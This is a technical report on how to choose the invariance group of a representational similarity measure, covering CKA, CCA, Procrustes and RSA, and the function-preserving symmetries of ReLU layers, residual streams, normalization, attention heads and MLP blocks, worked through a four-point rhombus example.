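# Choosing the invariance group of a representational similarity measure

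## What does it mean for two representations to be the same up to a transformation?

Representational similarity measures are numerical methods for comparing how two neural networks encode the same inputs. A network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, that each produce one number, called an activation. A layer's activations together are its representation of the input. Researchers compare representations to see whether networks trained from different random starting points learn similar ones, how the layers of one network differ, or how closely an artificial network's activations resemble brain recordings. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey more than thirty measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) still describes the choice among them as unsettled.

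Much of the disagreement about similarity measures is over which differences between representations to ignore. Two representations can differ in the order of their units, in overall scale, or by a rotation of the activation space, and a measure has to treat some such differences as irrelevant. The transformations that don't affect a measure's value form its invariance group, and two representations can be called "the same" only relative to that group.

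### The representation matrix

The representation matrix X contains the activations of one network layer, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p recorded units. Analysts usually subtract each column's mean first.

This section uses one small example, in which two units respond to four inputs with the activations (3,0), (0,1), (−3,0) and (0,−1). If we plot the inputs with one axis per unit, they form the corners of a rhombus. Its long diagonal (length 6) lies along the axis of unit 1, and its short diagonal (length 2) lies along the axis of unit 2.

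Recording a second network's responses to the same inputs gives a table Y. The rows of X and Y correspond because each row represents the same input in both tables, but the columns don't, since unit 1 of the first network has no designated partner in the second. The two layers may also have different numbers of units. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a shuffled copy of a network. Reordering the units changes nothing of interest, yet subtracting the tables entry by entry gives a non-zero distance. In the example, swapping the two columns of X puts the copy at a distance of √40, about 6.3, from the original, which is as far as X lies from any table of equal norm whose columns have zero correlation with their counterparts in X.

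The choice of inputs, which form the rows of the table, also affects the comparison. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that someone makes this choice before applying any measure, so no invariance can correct for it. In their study of vowels in fifteen languages, changing which vowel categories were compared moved the gap between two kinds of speech representation by 0.146 on average, when the gap itself was 0.0545. Every statement of sameness below is relative to a fixed set of inputs.

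### Groups and orbits

Here, a transformation is a rule that turns one representation matrix into another of the same shape. It acts on the activations and keeps the inputs in the same order. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the transformation that does nothing, applying one member after another always gives a member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set.

These conditions allow "same up to a transformation" to behave like sameness. Suppose we call two representations the same whenever a rotation of at most 10 degrees relates them. Then A could be the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C are 20 degrees apart and count as different. The set of all rotations avoids this problem because one rotation followed by another is also a rotation.

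The orbit of X is the set of all tables that transformations in the group G can produce from X. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) gives the standard notation, G·x = {g·x : g in G}. The example's orbit has two members under permutations, the table and its column-swapped copy, and infinitely many under rotations, one for each angle. Two orbits that share a member are identical, as *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) notes for images, so orbits divide the set of all tables into non-overlapping subsets.

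In the definition Klabunde and colleagues use, a measure m is invariant to a group if m(X, Y) = m(g(X), h(Y)) for all tables X and Y and all g and h in the group. The transformations g and h need not match, because each network may have its own arbitrary rotation. The score therefore depends only on the orbits of the two tables, not on which member of each orbit the analyst recorded.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that returns 1 for every pair of representations is invariant to every transformation. The survey therefore adds the converse requirement that a measure should distinguish any two representations in different orbits. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) accordingly treats the invariance class as part of a measure's scientific meaning.

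### The candidate groups

Eight sets of transformations cover most of the debate. The rhombus gives a picture of each.

- Permutation: X → XP, where P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The units change order. The long diagonal of the rhombus moves from the first axis to the second.
- Per-unit scaling: X → XD, where D is diagonal with positive entries. Each unit gets its own gain. The rhombus can widen into a square or flatten to a sliver, but its diagonals stay on the axes.
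- Translation: X → X + 1bᵀ, which adds the same vector b to every row. The rhombus slides to another place.
- Isotropic scaling: X → aX with a > 0. The rhombus grows or shrinks and keeps its proportions.
- Orthogonal transformation: X → XQ with QᵀQ = I. The rhombus turns about the origin or flips into its mirror image, and every distance and angle between inputs survives.
- Invertible linear transformation: X → XA, where A is any matrix with an inverse. The rhombus can become any parallelogram centred on the origin, however slanted or thin. Parallel lines stay parallel.
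- Continuous invertible map: each row x becomes h(x), where h is a homeomorphism, which *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) defines as a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. Picture the plane as a rubber sheet that one may stretch and bend unevenly but may not tear or glue.
- Arbitrary one-to-one map: h no longer has to be continuous. The corners can scatter anywhere, provided that two different activation vectors never land on the same spot. All that survives is which inputs have different activations.

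Most of these groups are nested. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal (Khosla and Williams, 2023, *Soft Matching Distance*), every orthogonal matrix is invertible, every invertible linear map is a homeomorphism (continuous with a continuous inverse), and every homeomorphism is one-to-one. A second chain runs from isotropic scaling through per-unit scaling to the invertible linear maps. The two chains stay separate until they reach the invertible linear maps, because rotating the rhombus by 45 degrees is not a per-unit scaling and stretching one axis is not a rotation. So a measure that ignores rotations and isotropic scaling still changes when the gain of one unit changes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes this limit for its own invariants. Translations are not linear, since a linear map keeps the origin in place. Together with the invertible linear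 maps, they generate the affine group, which the homeomorphisms contain.

Each step up the first chain discards detail. The distances between activity patterns don't show the roles of individual neurons, and *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) describes topology as a step more abstract than distances.

A similarity measure that ignores rotations and the scaling of each unit must also ignore every other invertible linear transformation. The singular value decomposition writes any invertible matrix as A = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with positive entries. Applying A to a representation X therefore gives XA = ((XU)S)Vᵀ, which rotates X, scales each axis separately, and rotates the result again. The measure gives the same score after each of these steps, and so after A. Even a shear is equivalent to a rotation, a scaling of each axis and another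 rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use this argument to explain why they require invariance to isotropic scaling but not to separate scaling of each unit.

### Two ways to build an invariant measure

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, sort existing measures into two camps. One camp fits an alignment before comparing. Choose a group G and compute

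d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖X − YT‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With permutations for G this is the one-to-one matching distance. With orthogonal transformations it is the Procrustes distance, the distance left over after the best rotation of one representation onto the other. If the layers differ in width, one can pad the narrower table with columns of zeros before rotating.

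Williams and colleagues prove in their supplement that the minimum is a proper distance between orbits whenever G is a group of isometries, meaning transformations that preserve distances between tables. The minimum is zero exactly when X and Y share an orbit, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Symmetry holds because T⁻¹ preserves lengths, so ‖X − YT‖ = ‖XT⁻¹ − Y‖, and because G is a group, so it also contains T⁻¹. Aligning Y to X therefore gives the same minimum as aligning X to Y. The triangle inequality follows similarly. Aligning Y to a third table and then that table to X is also an alignment in G, so the best direct alignment is at least as good.

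The other kind of measure skips the fitting and compares quantities that the group leaves unchanged. For orthogonal transformations, the natural choice is XXᵀ, the n-by-n table of inner products between inputs, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The pattern of these inner products is the representational geometry. Once the columns are centred, the distances between inputs describe the same geometry. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between two such tables. For centred columns, linear CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and then correlates the two lists of distances.

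For centred tables, XXᵀ discards only the rotation. Harvey and colleagues note that two representations have the same distances between inputs if and only if their Procrustes distance is zero. They also show that the Procrustes distance between X and Y equals the Bures distance, familiar from quantum information theory, between XXᵀ and YYᵀ.

When G is the group of all invertible linear maps, the fitting error depends on which network is the target, because these maps can stretch lengths and the symmetry step above fails. Minimising ‖X − YA‖ over A is then ordinary least-squares regression of X on Y. (Regression also allows matrices without an inverse, but invertible ones come arbitrarily close to them, so the infimum of the error is the same.)

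Suppose a second network W gives the four inputs the activations (0,1), (1,−1), (0,1) and (−1,−1). Its first unit matches unit 2 of X, and its second is uncorrelated with every unit in X. Predicting X from W recovers the short diagonal of the rhombus but none of the long one. The squared entries of the corresponding columns of X sum to 2 and 18, so the fraction of variance explained, R², is 2/20 = 0.10. Predicting W from X recovers 2 of a total of 6, so R² is 0.33. Kornblith and colleagues give the formula for predicting X from Y as R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖², where Q_Y is an orthonormal basis for the columns of Y. An invertible linear transformation of the predictor Y doesn't change the span of its columns, so it doesn't change the score. Stretching the target X unevenly can change the score, because the formula uses X itself rather than a basis for its columns.

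Whitening both tables, as the formula already does with the predictor, fixes this problem. Whitening replaces X by X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), which makes the columns uncorrelated and gives each of them unit length. If A is invertible, whitened X and whitened XA are orthonormal bases of the same space, so they can differ only by an orthogonal transformation. An orthogonal alignment of the whitened tables is then symmetric and is unaffected by any invertible linear map. Williams and colleagues show that this is canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in another form. CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One common score is the average of these correlations. For X and W the correlations are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5 whichever network comes first.

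### Common measures and what they ignore

The table assumes centred columns, so every measure in it also ignores translation. Mean matched correlation pairs the units of two networks one to one and averages the correlations of the pairs. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the leading principal components of each network's activations, usually enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and runs CCA on them.

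| Measure | Permutation | Orthogonal | Isotropic scaling | Per-unit scaling | All invertible linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching distance | yes | no | if normalised | no | no |
| Mean matched correlation | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | if normalised | no | no |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
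| Regression R² | yes | yes | yes | predictor only | predictor only |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | if the same subspace survives | if the same subspace survives |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

RSA and CKA have identical rows because they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, as Williams (2024) shows in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*.

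A measure's name does not always determine its invariances. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) count at least twelve variants of CKA alone. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) list the preprocessing needed by each of the 24 measures in their benchmark, *ReSi*. Invariance to translation and overall scale often depends on whether the analyst centres the columns or normalises the table. The invariances of RSA also depend on the distance used. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, use one minus the Pearson correlation between inputs and describe the result as invariant to orthogonal transformations. Strictly, that is true of Euclidean distance but not of this one, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's mean across units, and a rotation can change that mean.

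Projection-weighted CCA averages the canonical correlations with weights taken from the raw activations. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) lists it among the measures that remove per-unit rescaling exactly, whereas Kornblith and colleagues list it as invariant to neither linear nor orthogonal transformations. Each description fits a different test. When a layer is compared with a rescaled copy of itself, every canonical correlation is 1, so any weighted average is also 1. But when the layer is compared with another network, rescaling the layer changes the weights and therefore the score. Invariance in the sense defined above requires the score to stay the same in this second comparison.

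### The four inputs under rotation and stretching

Rotating the rhombus by 45 degrees preserves the distances between inputs, so XXᵀ does not change and CKA is 1. CCA is also 1, since a rotation is an invertible linear map. But each unit of the rotated network responds to a mixture of both diagonals, and the long diagonal dominates the mixture. In the best one-to-one matching, the old unit 1 correlates at 0.95 with its partner and the old unit 2 at only 0.32, for a mean of 0.63. Khosla and Williams explain that, in general, many different sets of single-neuron responses produce the same geometry.

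Stretching the second axis of the original representation threefold turns the rhombus into a square. Each unit still correlates perfectly with its original activations, so matched correlation and CCA both stay at 1. But the geometry changes, because inputs 2 and 4 were a third as far apart as inputs 1 and 3, and now the two distances are equal. CKA detects this change through the sums of squares along the two axes, which go from (18, 2) to (18, 18). Its value is the cosine of the angle between these two lists, 360/461, or about 0.78.

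The invariance group determines which pairs of representations count as perfectly similar, but not how fast the score falls for other pairs. The cosine of the best Procrustes alignment ignores the same transformations as CKA, yet it is 0.89 for the stretched copy. Such differences also appear in large models. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared eleven language models of about seven billion parameters using four measures with shared invariances. On a commonsense reasoning test, the measures' patterns of similarity between models had an average rank correlation of only 0.35. Falcon stood out as dissimilar on two measures, but much less so on the other two.

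### What a larger group costs

If one group contains another, any two representations that are the same under the smaller group are the same under the larger one, but the reverse is not always true. Minimising a fixed distance over a larger group never raises the minimum. For example, the rotated rhombus lies about 3.4 from the original after the best permutation and 0 after the best rotation. Wu and colleagues order their fitted measures in this way, from soft matching (a version of one-to-one matching for layers of unequal width) through Procrustes to unrestricted linear prediction. Williams and colleagues observe that looser alignments also need more inputs, because a flexible map can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

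Enlarging the group thus weakens a claim that two representations are the same and strengthens a claim that they differ. Sameness up to permutation means that the same units recur in both networks, while sameness up to an arbitrary one-to-one map means only that both layers separate the same inputs. A matched correlation of 0.63 may reflect only a rotation, as it does for the turned rhombus. The CCA score of 0.5 between X and W is stronger evidence of a difference, because no rotation, change of gain or shear of either layer would make the two match.

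## Which changes of coordinates can a network absorb without changing its output?

One way to choose an invariance group is to look at which changes to a network's weights leave its output the same. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant part of this redundancy to symmetries. A function-preserving symmetry is a change of parameters that keeps the output the same on every input. Some of these symmetries alter the hidden activations. For example, reordering the units of a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights reorders the columns of the representation matrix without changing the output. The architecture determines which symmetries exist, and they differ between layers of the same network.

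Below, h is the column vector of one layer's activations on a single input. Changing h to Mh turns the representation matrix X into XMᵀ.

### Two linear layers in a row

Suppose one layer computes h = W₁x + b₁ and the next computes y = W₂h + b₂, with no nonlinearity between them. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The hidden activations become Ah, but the output stays the same because W₂A⁻¹Ah + b₂ = W₂h + b₂. For example, if we triple the gain of one unit, we divide its outgoing weights by three. The biases can also absorb a translation. If every h becomes h + c, subtracting W₂c from b₂ restores the output.

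So in a linear network, the four inputs of the rhombus could be at the corners of any parallelogram without changing the network's output.

### What a nonlinearity allows

Most layers apply an activation function σ to each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Write z = W₁x + b₁ for the pre-activations, the values before σ acts. Replacing W₁ and b₁ by AW₁ and Ab₁ now gives σ(Az). The next layer can restore the output if one fixed invertible matrix B satisfies

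σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

because W₂B⁻¹ can then take the place of W₂. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of invertible matrices A for which such a B exists the intertwiner group of σ.

If σ(I) is invertible, A determines B. Substituting each standard basis vector for z in σ(Az) = Bσ(z) gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on every entry of the matrix, so B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹. B transforms the activations recorded after the nonlinearity, and it sometimes differs from A. In the table, P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix.

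| Activation function | Change before the nonlinearity (A) | Change after it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | any invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid | P | A |
| GELU | P | A |
| ReLU | PD, with positive entries in D | A |
| Leaky ReLU, negative slope between 0 and 1 | PD, with positive entries in D | A |
| Gaussian | PD, with entries ±1 in D | A without its minus signs |
| Power zᵈ, d at least 2 | PD, with non-zero entries in D | A with each entry raised to the power d |

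The Gaussian function has the same value at z and −z, so reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights does not change its activation. This is why the sign flips appear in the middle column but not in the last.

Every nonlinear function in the table excludes mixing between units. To see why, write out the condition for unit i, σ(Σₖ aᵢₖzₖ) = Σₖ bᵢₖσ(zₖ), and differentiate with respect to zⱼ:

aᵢⱼ σ′(Σₖ aᵢₖzₖ) = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ).

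Suppose row i of A has two non-zero entries, one of them aᵢⱼ. We can then vary the other unit's pre-activation while holding zⱼ fixed. This leaves the right side unchanged, but the argument of σ′ on the left takes every real value, so σ′ would have to be constant and σ linear. Each row of A therefore has a single non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for any non-constant, nonlinear σ that is differentiable except at finitely many points.

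The remaining question, for a single unit, is which numbers λ make σ(λz) a fixed multiple of σ(z) for all z. For ReLU, every positive λ works, since max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z). For the sigmoid, only λ = 1 works, since setting z = 0 shows that the multiple must be 1 and the function is strictly increasing. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Relative Representations* that the groups for ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid all consist of a permutation times a diagonal matrix, and differ only in which diagonal matrices they allow.

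The definition is slightly too strict for the sigmoid. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the next layer can absorb a sign flip in a unit's input by negating the unit's outgoing weights and adjusting its own bias. The definition excludes this flip because B is a matrix and can't add the constant.

### The rhombus through a ReLU

If the four corners of the rhombus, (3,0), (0,1), (−3,0) and (0,−1), are pre-activations, ReLU maps them to (3,0), (0,1), (0,0) and (0,0), so inputs 3 and 4 become indistinguishable.

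Godfrey and colleagues illustrate the ReLU group with the matrix A that sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, 2z₁), swapping the two units and doubling one of them. Applying A to the pre-activation vectors (3,0), (0,1), (−3,0) and (0,−1) gives (0,6), (1,0), (0,−6) and (−1,0), which ReLU turns into (0,6), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,0). Applying ReLU first and then A gives the same four vectors. If the outgoing weights were w₁ and w₂, changing them to w₂ and w₁/2 leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

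Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees instead sends input 3 to (−2.12, −2.12), which ReLU maps to (0, 0), and input 4 to (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU maps to (0.71, 0). The original layer gave both inputs the activations (0, 0). To recover those activations, a matrix B would have to send (0.71, 0) to (0, 0), so it would ignore the first rotated coordinate for every input. Later weights therefore can't reproduce the old function in general.

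### Exact and approximate symmetries

Membership in the group is all or nothing, which can be misleading. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.99 it is almost linear, yet its intertwiner group is the same as that of ReLU. At a slope of exactly 1 the function becomes the identity, and the group becomes all invertible matrices. A network with a slope of 0.99 could presumably absorb a rotation with little error, but the group only includes changes that the network can absorb exactly.

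GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also narrowly fails to admit scaling. The two functions agree far from zero and differ within a few units of it. Godfrey and colleagues measured the gap between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) for normally distributed z, and its root-mean-square size approaches 0.127λ for large λ. This gap is small enough to make scaling an approximate symmetry.

The answer also depends on whether the activation function may change. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* describes neural teleportation, an operation that rescales a unit by τ and replaces its activation function f(z) with τf(z/τ). This preserves the network's output for any f. For ReLU with positive τ, the replacement equals the original function, so the architecture stays the same, but a teleported GELU unit usually has a new activation function.

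### The neuron axes under ReLU

Each neuron's positive axis is a ray from the origin. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of these rays to itself. Permutations exchange the rays, and positive scaling moves points along them.

They also prove a converse: if the group maps a finite set of rays to itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. The set can't contain a ray through a vector with two non-zero coordinates, because multiplying one of those coordinates by each positive t gives a different ray, and the set would need to contain all of them. In this sense, the group determines the individual neurons without anyone specifying them in advance.

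The converse depends on the scaling. Permutations of n units form a finite group, so under permutations alone any ray has at most n! images, and the ray through (1, 1, …, 1) doesn't move. So the argument doesn't carry over to GELU or sigmoid layers, even though those layers have fewer exact symmetries. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions.

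### Compensating for a change and producing it

A network can absorb a change of coordinates only if its earlier layers can produce the new coordinates with different weights in the same architecture and if its later weights can change to compensate.

Suppose we record activations after a ReLU and the next layer is linear with weights W₂. The next layer can compensate for any invertible map M of the activations by using W₂M⁻¹ instead, but the ReLU layer can't always produce the transformed activations. For example, rotating the activation vector (1, 0) clockwise by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), and a ReLU layer can't output a negative number. Some maps that keep every activation non-negative also fail. Replacing unit 1 with the sum of units 1 and 2 gives max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂), which generally bends in two places, whereas a single ReLU unit acting on the same inputs bends in only one.

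If we record the pre-activations z instead, replacing W₁ with AW₁ produces Az for any matrix A. The next layer's weights can't always undo this change, because the ReLU is applied first, as the rotated rhombus showed. The group is again permutations with positive scaling, although for post-activations the ReLU limited which changes the earlier weights could produce.

Fitting a linear readout to recorded activations tests only whether the readout can compensate for a change of coordinates. It can do so for any invertible linear map, whether or not the network could have produced the transformed activations.

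Godfrey and colleagues tested compensation experimentally in a five-layer convolutional network that classifies the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset with about 87 per cent accuracy. They removed its batch normalization to match the theory, then transformed one layer, froze it and retrained the layers after it. The transformation came from the ReLU group in some runs and was a random orthogonal matrix in others. Over ten trials, the loss of accuracy was "significantly smaller" with transformations from the ReLU group than with orthogonal matrices.

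For the ReLU group, theory guarantees that some setting of the later weights restores the original function exactly. Any loss in those runs comes from imperfect retraining, so they are a useful control for the orthogonal runs. The result supports the theory for a small ReLU network and for rotations that mix all directions. It does not show how much loss a slight rotation would cause, or a rotation confined to directions in which the activations barely vary.

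A particular network may also absorb changes of coordinates beyond those its architecture guarantees. If a ReLU unit is zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value. If several units are positive on every input, ReLU acts on them as the identity, and the surrounding weights can mix them linearly as long as the biases keep the mixtures positive. These symmetries depend on the trained weights and the range of inputs, so they can appear or disappear during training.

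### How layers become tied together

In a plain feedforward network, each hidden layer can have its own change of coordinates. Let Aₘ be the change at layer m before the nonlinearity and Bₘ the corresponding change after it. Replacing each weight matrix Wₘ by AₘWₘBₘ₋₁⁻¹ and each bias bₘ by Aₘbₘ, with no change at the input or output, preserves the network's function. Godfrey and colleagues prove by induction that the activations at layer m then change by Bₘ alone, because the changes at other layers cancel. The units in one layer can therefore be reordered without altering the activations of neighbouring layers.

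In a network with residual connections, layers cannot all change coordinates independently. A residual block adds its input to its output, so h becomes h + g(h). If a matrix M transforms the incoming activations and N transforms the block's contribution, the sum becomes Mh + Ng(h), which in general is a single linear transformation of h + g(h) only if M and N are equal. All points joined by residual connections must therefore share one matrix. Layers inside a block can still change coordinates independently, because the block's weights can undo the change before the addition.

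The last operation in the block determines which shared matrices are possible. In the residual networks that Godfrey and colleagues analyse, each block ends in a ReLU, so it can multiply its contribution only by a matrix in the ReLU group, and the shared matrix must belong to that group too. A block that ends in a linear layer can multiply its contribution by any invertible matrix.

If we compare two networks by joining them inside a residual block, a map fitted at the join does not act on the activations that the skip path carries around it. As a result, two copies of one network that differ only by function-preserving symmetries can fail to match there if they use different coordinates on the skip path.

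Batch normalization standardises each unit over a batch of inputs, then applies a learned gain and bias. Scaling a unit's incoming weights by a positive number therefore has no effect after standardisation. Scaling the learned gain and bias by a positive number does change the unit's activation, but the next weights can compensate when a ReLU follows. Each unit thus has two independent scalings that leave the network's output unchanged, and only the second changes the activations. The recorded representation still changes only by permutations and positive scaling.

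### The residual stream of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, represent each token of text by a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer updates. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately, read from the stream and add their results back. Both blocks end in a linear layer, and no activation function acts directly on the stream, so without normalization the weights could absorb any invertible matrix applied to it.

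In most current designs, though, each block normalises the residual stream before reading it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains treat coordinates differently, so a rotation doesn't commute with them. We can fold them into the following linear layer by replacing its weights W with W·diag(g) and setting every gain to 1. The remaining operation only fixes the vector's length, so it commutes with any rotation R: RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x). The output is then unchanged if we multiply all weights that write to the stream by R on the left, and all weights that read from it by Rᵀ on the right. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* uses this construction to admit every orthogonal transformation in RMSNorm models.

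A network cannot absorb a stretch of one coordinate before RMSNorm. RMSNorm maps (3,0) to (1.41, 0) and (0,1) to (0, 1.41), and tripling the second coordinate beforehand changes neither result. A compensating matrix would have to leave both results unchanged, so it would have to be the identity. But (1,1) normalises to itself and its stretched version (1,3) normalises to (0.45, 1.34), so the identity does not work. In general, if applying a matrix A before RMSNorm has the same effect as applying a matrix B after it, B must be orthogonal, because all normalised vectors in d dimensions have length √d and B must map that sphere to itself. A can then differ from B only by a positive factor, which the network can also absorb, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. Linear CKA is invariant to the same rotations and rescalings.

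LayerNorm first subtracts the mean across the vector's coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction. If a rotation moved other information into that direction, LayerNorm would remove that information too. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* therefore admits only orthogonal transformations that map the all-ones vector to itself. In three dimensions, these include the rotations about the axis through (1,1,1). In two dimensions, they are only the identity and the swap of the two units. Orthogonal transformations that reverse the all-ones vector would also work.

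We can avoid the restriction by folding the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream. LayerNorm then has no mean left to remove, so RMSNorm can replace it, which restores the full set of rotations. The modified network computes the same function but has a different normalization layer, so the full set of rotations is not a symmetry of the original architecture.

Engineers already change the coordinates of the residual stream when compressing language models. QuaRot applies fixed orthogonal transformations to the stream and absorbs them into the adjacent weights. SpinQuant learns the transformations instead. At full numerical precision, these transformations don't change the model's function.

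### Inside attention heads

An attention head has its own coordinates, separate from those of the stream. It computes a query q = W_Q x for one token and a key k = W_K x′ for another, and their inner product qᵀk determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix M and the keys by (Mᵀ)⁻¹ leaves the inner product unchanged, because qᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk. When each head has its own queries and keys, each can use a different M.

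The head then averages value vectors v = W_V x over the tokens and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Averaging is linear, so replacing W_V by NW_V and W_O by W_O N⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible N. Reordering whole heads also leaves it unchanged. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues introduce a rotation symmetry for transformers and use it to merge models, because permutations alone are discrete and limited for that purpose.

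Many language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the changes of coordinates that queries and keys can absorb. It splits their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The inner product becomes qᵀR_δk, where R_δ is the rotation for a distance of δ tokens. A change M preserves this product only if MᵀR_δ(Mᵀ)⁻¹ = R_δ at every distance, so Mᵀ must commute with all these rotations.

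Since the pairs rotate at different speeds, M can't mix them. Within a pair, only a rotation combined with a scaling commutes with every rotation of the plane. Multiplying the queries in a pair by a nonzero factor, dividing the keys by the same factor, and rotating both by the same angle therefore leaves the attention scores unchanged. For a head with 128 coordinates, this restriction reduces the number of continuous parameters in M from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding isn't applied to the values, so it doesn't restrict their changes of coordinates.

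### Inside MLP blocks

The intertwiner group applies directly to the hidden units of a transformer's MLP block, which sit between two linear layers. Zhang and colleagues say that permutations fully characterise the equivalences of MLPs. That fits GELU units in general position, but ReLU units also allow positive scaling.

Gated MLPs, which are common in recent language models, allow each hidden unit to be rescaled whatever the activation function. They compute σ(W_G x) and multiply it, unit by unit, by a second linear projection W_U x. Because the product is linear in W_U x, we can multiply any row of W_U by a non-zero number, even a negative one, and divide the matching outgoing weights by the same number. This changes the scale or sign of the hidden activations without changing the output.

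The table lists the coordinate changes that the weights can absorb in each part of a transformer. It applies when each head has separate queries and keys, with no extra normalization inside the head.

| Component | Absorbable changes | Shared across layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling | yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | orthogonal transformations that fix the mean direction, isotropic scaling | yes |
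| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | any invertible matrix on the queries, its inverse transpose on the keys | no |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | one rotation and one scaling per coordinate pair | no |
| Values | any invertible matrix | no |
| MLP units, GELU | permutations | no |
| MLP units, ReLU | permutations, positive per-unit scaling | no |
| MLP units, gated | permutations, non-zero per-unit scaling | no |

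These freedoms differ in size. Under RMSNorm, the rotations of a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates have 8,386,560 continuous parameters. Fixing the mean direction removes only 4,095 of them. A ReLU layer of the same width has 4,096 continuous parameters, one gain per unit, and a GELU layer has none.

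## Should a measure ignore every change that leaves the output the same?

The symmetries of a layer suggest a rule for choosing the invariance group, and the argument for it is short:

1. A statistic that describes the function a network computes must have a single value for each function.
2. Many settings of the weights compute the same function but produce different hidden activations.
3. So the statistic must have the same value for all of those settings.

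Karasan's *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* states that invariance to such reparameterizations is necessary for interpreting a statistic as a property of a model's function. Under this condition, a similarity measure's invariance group must contain every function-preserving symmetry of the layer. The group may also be larger, so the condition can rule out measures but isn't enough to choose one.

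The standard so far has been that two networks compute the same function only if their outputs agree on every input. Under a looser standard, the condition would require a measure to ignore more changes. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers tasks that respect a symmetry of the inputs. Relabelling which input evokes which response according to that symmetry does not change the achievable performance on these tasks. None of the groups in this report covers that relabelling, because it acts on the rows of the representation matrix.

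### A component count that depends on the axes

Karasan tested the condition on a method for judging whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method records a language model's activations on the passage and keeps the leading principal components. It then scores the correct answer by how much of the answer's activation lies in the span of those components. If the score is above a threshold, the method classifies the passage as containing the evidence.

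Parallel analysis is a method for choosing how many components to keep. It shuffles each column of the representation matrix separately, which destroys correlations between units but preserves each unit's distribution. Starting from the largest component, it keeps each one whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the same-ranked component's variance in the shuffled data, and stops at the first one that doesn't.

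A rotation can change this count. Suppose many inputs are split equally among the four corners of the rhombus. The two units are uncorrelated, with variances of 4.5 and 0.5. The largest variance in the shuffled data is never below 4.5, so the observed 4.5 doesn't exceed it and the count is 0. Rotating the data by 45 degrees leaves the components' variances at 4.5 and 0.5 but gives each unit a variance of 2.5. Shuffling then removes the correlation between the units and leaves a variance of about 2.5 in every direction. The first component's variance of 4.5 exceeds this, so the count is 1.

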